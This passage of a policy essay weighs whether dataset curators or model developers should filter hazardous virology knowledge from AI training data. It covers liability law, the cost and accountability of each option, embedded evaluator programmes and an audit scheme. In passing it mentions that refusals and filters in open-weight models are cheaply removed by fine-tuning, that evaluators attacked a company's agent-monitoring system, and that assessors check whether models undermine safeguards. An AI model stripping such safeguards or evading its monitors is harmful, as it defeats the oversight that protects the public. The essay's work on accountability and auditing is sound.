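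The families could answer that someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. But this argument helps the families only once a court has found a defect. The example also differs from this case because the hacker attacks someone else's product, while the Frenchman used his own copy of the model to attack strangers.

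The AI Act might offer the families a better route. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The law firm Freshfields argues that courts should consider some AI Act duties, including those in Article 55, when deciding whether a product is defective. If a court agreed, the company could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing the risk, because researchers had repeatedly shown how easily users can remove refusals from open-weight models.

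The families would also have to show that the model made a difference, since the same methods were on the web. If this is too difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume that the model made a difference once the families show that it is likely. The company would have to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refused, a court would presume a defect.

Filtering could improve the company's legal position even though no rule requires it. If the company had filtered out the virology and the attacker had restored it by fine-tuning the model on papers, the hazardous knowledge would have been added after release. Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product left their control. This defence is weaker for a company that relies on refusal training, because its model contained the knowledge all along. The families might reply that the filtered model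 was also defective, because anyone could undo the filter for $50.

If the attacker had instead used the model for a software exploit against a business, the business could claim nothing under the directive, which compensates only people and excludes property used solely for work. A patient injured because a hospital's computers failed could still claim.

In the US, families could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce its penalties. They would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law and persuade a court that the company owed a duty of care to strangers whom a criminal harmed with its model.

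The nonprofit would probably not be liable under the directive, so a company that had paid compensation could not use the directive to recover the money from it. But the directive leaves national negligence law in place. A curator that had ignored a specific warning about a dangerous document would be easier to sue than one that had never looked for such documents. That gives curators a reason to act on warnings, but it could also make them reluctant to search their own datasets.

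## Who can be checked and held to account?

It is usually better to place a duty on model developers than on curators, because developers can do more to prevent the harm and are easier to hold accountable. Curators are easier to check, since anyone can inspect what they publish, while outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for what it filtered. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced wider access for outside evaluators working inside the companies, but the assignments described so far don't cover filtering.

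### Two tests for placing a duty

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a railway can build a gate at a crossing for less than it would cost drivers to stop and look every time, the railway should pay for collisions, even if some drivers were careless. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test in 1972 so that a court only has to decide who is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it and act on that comparison. The court doesn't have to work out the best precaution itself.

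The other test starts from the "many hands" problem, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed, so no one person seemed to be at fault. A duty should therefore go to someone others can identify and hold to account. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the problem to chains of separate organisations that supply each other with data and models. Each organisation can see only a few links up or down the chain, a limit the three researchers call the accountability horizon.

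The tests can disagree, because the party who could prevent a harm most cheaply may be one that nobody can find or penalise.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Calabresi's test counts both the cost of a precaution and the harm that remains after it. Filtering by a curator seems to cost less, because the curator filters once for everyone, but the test also requires comparing the harm that would remain under each option.

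Suppose ten developers train on the same corpus of 550 billion tokens, and labels for the filter already exist. One filtering run costs $11,520, as estimated earlier for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Suppose also that the corpus accounts for 60% of the harm the ten models might cause, and that text from the developers' private sources accounts for the rest. Let H be the expected harm if nobody filters, meaning the damage multiplied by its probability. If the filters work perfectly and the private text adds little to the cost of filtering, the totals are:

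Curator filters the corpus: $11,520 + 0.4H

Ten developers filter everything: 10 × $11,520 = $115,200

The developers' option is cheaper overall when 0.4H is more than $103,680, which means H is more than $259,200. A 1-in-100,000 chance of an attack that does $30 billion of damage has an expected cost of $300,000, which is above that threshold. If each filter prevented only half the harm it targets, the threshold would double to $518,400, which is still small compared with the harm a mass-casualty weapon could do. The 60% figure is made up, and nobody knows the real share.

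The curator could filter the public text, and each developer could filter only its own additions. This might take even less work, but each developer would then depend on a filter it had not tested on its own model.

The sum also leaves out the harmless knowledge that a filter removes, which may be the largest loss. A curator can't weigh that loss against the danger, because the same corpus might be used for a student's project or to train an open-weight model with trillions of parameters. The developer knows how capable its model is, who will use it and what other safeguards it has. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's version of the test, the duty should go to the developer.

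Filtering by the curator works better when a small developer would never think to filter. But such developers' models are usually weak, so they account for less of the harm.

### Who can be made to answer?

In the earlier example, a laboratory posts a virology method online. Common Crawl copies the page, a curator keeps it in a cleaned corpus, a developer trains a model on it, and someone later misuses the model. The laboratory, Common Crawl and the curator can each say that the model would probably have learned the method from another copy, but the developer can't, because it chose all the training data and the model wouldn't exist if the developer hadn't made it.

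The developer also knows which corpora it used and can read their documentation, while a curator rarely knows who has downloaded its data or what they built with it.

Developers can be hard to hold to account too. People with pseudonyms upload fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, and some large developers are in countries where a foreign regulator has little power. Common Crawl, LAION and Ai2 are easy to find because they are registered organisations with public addresses, but penalising them achieves little. A fine that would barely affect OpenAI could close an organisation with 18 staff, but copies of its archive would stay in circulation.

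Nissenbaum distinguishes accountability from liability, since someone can owe an explanation without owing compensation. The distinction fits curators because nobody can reliably trace a model's answer to one document among hundreds of millions, but a curator can still explain what it looked for, what it found and what it did about warnings.

### What outsiders can verify

A developer that says it filtered out hazardous knowledge is claiming that it ran a filter, that the filter removed the right text, and that this reduced the model's hazardous knowledge. Outsiders need different evidence to check each claim.

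Anyone can check the text of a public corpus by searching for a known document, running their own classifier, or comparing two versions. But the text alone doesn't show what a model would know after training on it. O'Brien and colleagues made that testable by publishing their code and the models they trained with and without the filter. Rosati and colleagues could then dispute the claims about tamper resistance by experimenting on the same models. Few commercial developers make that kind of challenge possible.

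Outsiders can test an open-weight model for hazardous knowledge, including after fine-tuning, but they can't tell how much of any missing knowledge is due to a filter. A closed model is harder to test because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse, which some developers have already given to outside testers. Neither test shows what the developer removed from the training data, and developers rarely describe it in detail.

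A confidential inspection could get around their worries about competitors and copyright lawsuits, if the inspector were allowed to see the data.

### Do the new evaluators get to see training data?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one form such an inspection could take, in which independent evaluators get a level of access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

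In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that evaluators would help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A data filter is part of a training pipeline, but the pledge is about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a well-aligned model can still know how to make a pathogen.

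Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information, including training information, is too sensitive to publish, and that the company will instead give evaluators deep access. That reasoning also applies to data filters, though it is not a promise to show them to evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so whether METR can read the removed documents may depend on whether those teams can.

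Even if METR saw the data, it might not be able to publish much about it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and a recipe for training data would fit that description. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence.

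OpenAI is more explicit about data. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which allow access to "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. But none of the four has announced that it will check which virology papers OpenAI removed before pretraining. Apollo will look at relevant training data to see whether training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, and Transluce will review tests for behaviour such as deception.

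An evaluator who wanted to check would have to ask the developer for access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides on requests for more access during the six-week pilot, and that Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people on site for four months and a right to explain publicly what limited their work. Apollo may need that right, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

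Critics want assessors to have broader access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Charnock and colleagues would address such ties by having evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and possibly wait before joining a company they have assessed.

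An evaluator could review a data filter with less access than most of these projects need. They would want the filter, a sample of what it removed, and test scores for models trained with and without it. Talking to staff would help, but the main evidence is in files. Charnock and colleagues say embedded assessments should cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models. Adding data filtering would be a modest extension, though it would require evaluators who know biology. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

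These arrangements cover two companies whose leading models are closed. They do nothing for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Dividing the duty

Neither party can do the whole job well, so one option is to divide it. Curators would document and label their data. Developers would filter, test and report. Hosts, the sites that store datasets and models for others to download, would control access to removed material. Each would publish some information and show the rest only to auditors:

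| Party | Publishes | Shows only to auditors | Easy way to evade the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curator | Sources, version history, subjects searched for, number of documents flagged, error rates | Labels on individual documents, samples of flagged text | Flag so much that the labels are useless |
| Developer | Subjects and training stages filtered, share of text removed, test scores with and without the filter | The filter, samples of removed text, detailed test results | Pick an easy test, or add hazardous text at a stage the report leaves out |
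| Host | Rules for access, number of applications and refusals | Access logs and the reasons for each decision | Approve nearly everyone |

Totals and error rates can be public because they don't help anyone find a document, but labels on individual documents have to stay private because they would lead an attacker straight to the worst text. Detailed test results are also risky to publish because they could show which subjects the filter missed.

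An auditor can't check a filter just by reading a random sample of what it kept. Suppose a corpus has 410 million documents and the filter missed 41,000 hazardous ones, or one in 10,000. The chance that 300 randomly chosen documents include none of them is:

0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The auditor would find nothing 97% of the time. A better audit would be to write, say, 200 new documents that resemble hazardous ones, mix them with ordinary text and run everything through the filter. If the filter caught 190, its catch rate on that kind of document would be about 95%, give or take three points. The documents could cover stand-in subjects like those in WMDP, so the audit would not create new hazardous material.

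A developer could still use a strict filter for the audit and a looser one for training. This would be harder if, before training began, the developer gave the auditor a digital fingerprint of the filtered corpus, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The auditor could then confirm that the corpus had stayed the same, but not that the developer had trained only on that corpus. An evaluator inside the company could compare the fingerprint with the training records, which is a good reason to include data filtering in embedded assessments.

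The reporting rules would have to be specific about test scores. Anthropic's "33% reduction" and its drop from 33.7% to 30.8% describe the same result, and a developer that could choose would publish the 33% figure. Developers should have to report raw scores, the score for guessing, and the scores after a standard fine-tuning attack. They should also have to file a new report whenever they add training data, because otherwise they could filter the first version of a model and put the knowledge back in the second. Some developers would still define the hazardous subject so narrowly that a filter had almost nothing to remove. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the subjects itself.

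Researchers already apply through a host, Hugging Face, for access to WMDP's collection of worrying papers. An auditor could test such a system by submitting applications from invented researchers with weak credentials and counting how many are approved. The system can't stop an approved user from uploading the papers elsewhere. It also gathers hazardous text in one place, so a single theft could expose all of it. Deleting the collection would be safer if nobody needs the removed documents for research or for methods such as DETER.

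Curators can avoid accountability most easily, because they can stop publishing their datasets. A company that releases a corpus today could keep the next one private and then owe only the report required of developers. The documentation required of curators therefore has to be cheap to produce, and any part that requires expert labels probably needs public money.

Some organisations would also have more than one role. Hugging Face publishes the FineWeb corpus, hosts other people's datasets and models, and is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. It could label a corpus, decide who sees the removed text, and audit a developer that trained on the rest. At a minimum, someone else should audit any model trained on its data.

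Dividing a duty can also bring back the problem of many hands. After an attack, the developer could say that it relied on the curator's labels, and the curator could say that the labels were only advice. To prevent this, the developer's duty would have to apply regardless of how the data was labeled. The curator would be responsible for describing its data honestly, and the developer for testing what its model had learned. A small developer that can't afford such tests could rely on a larger company's results for the same model, but only until it fine-tunes the model on its own documents.
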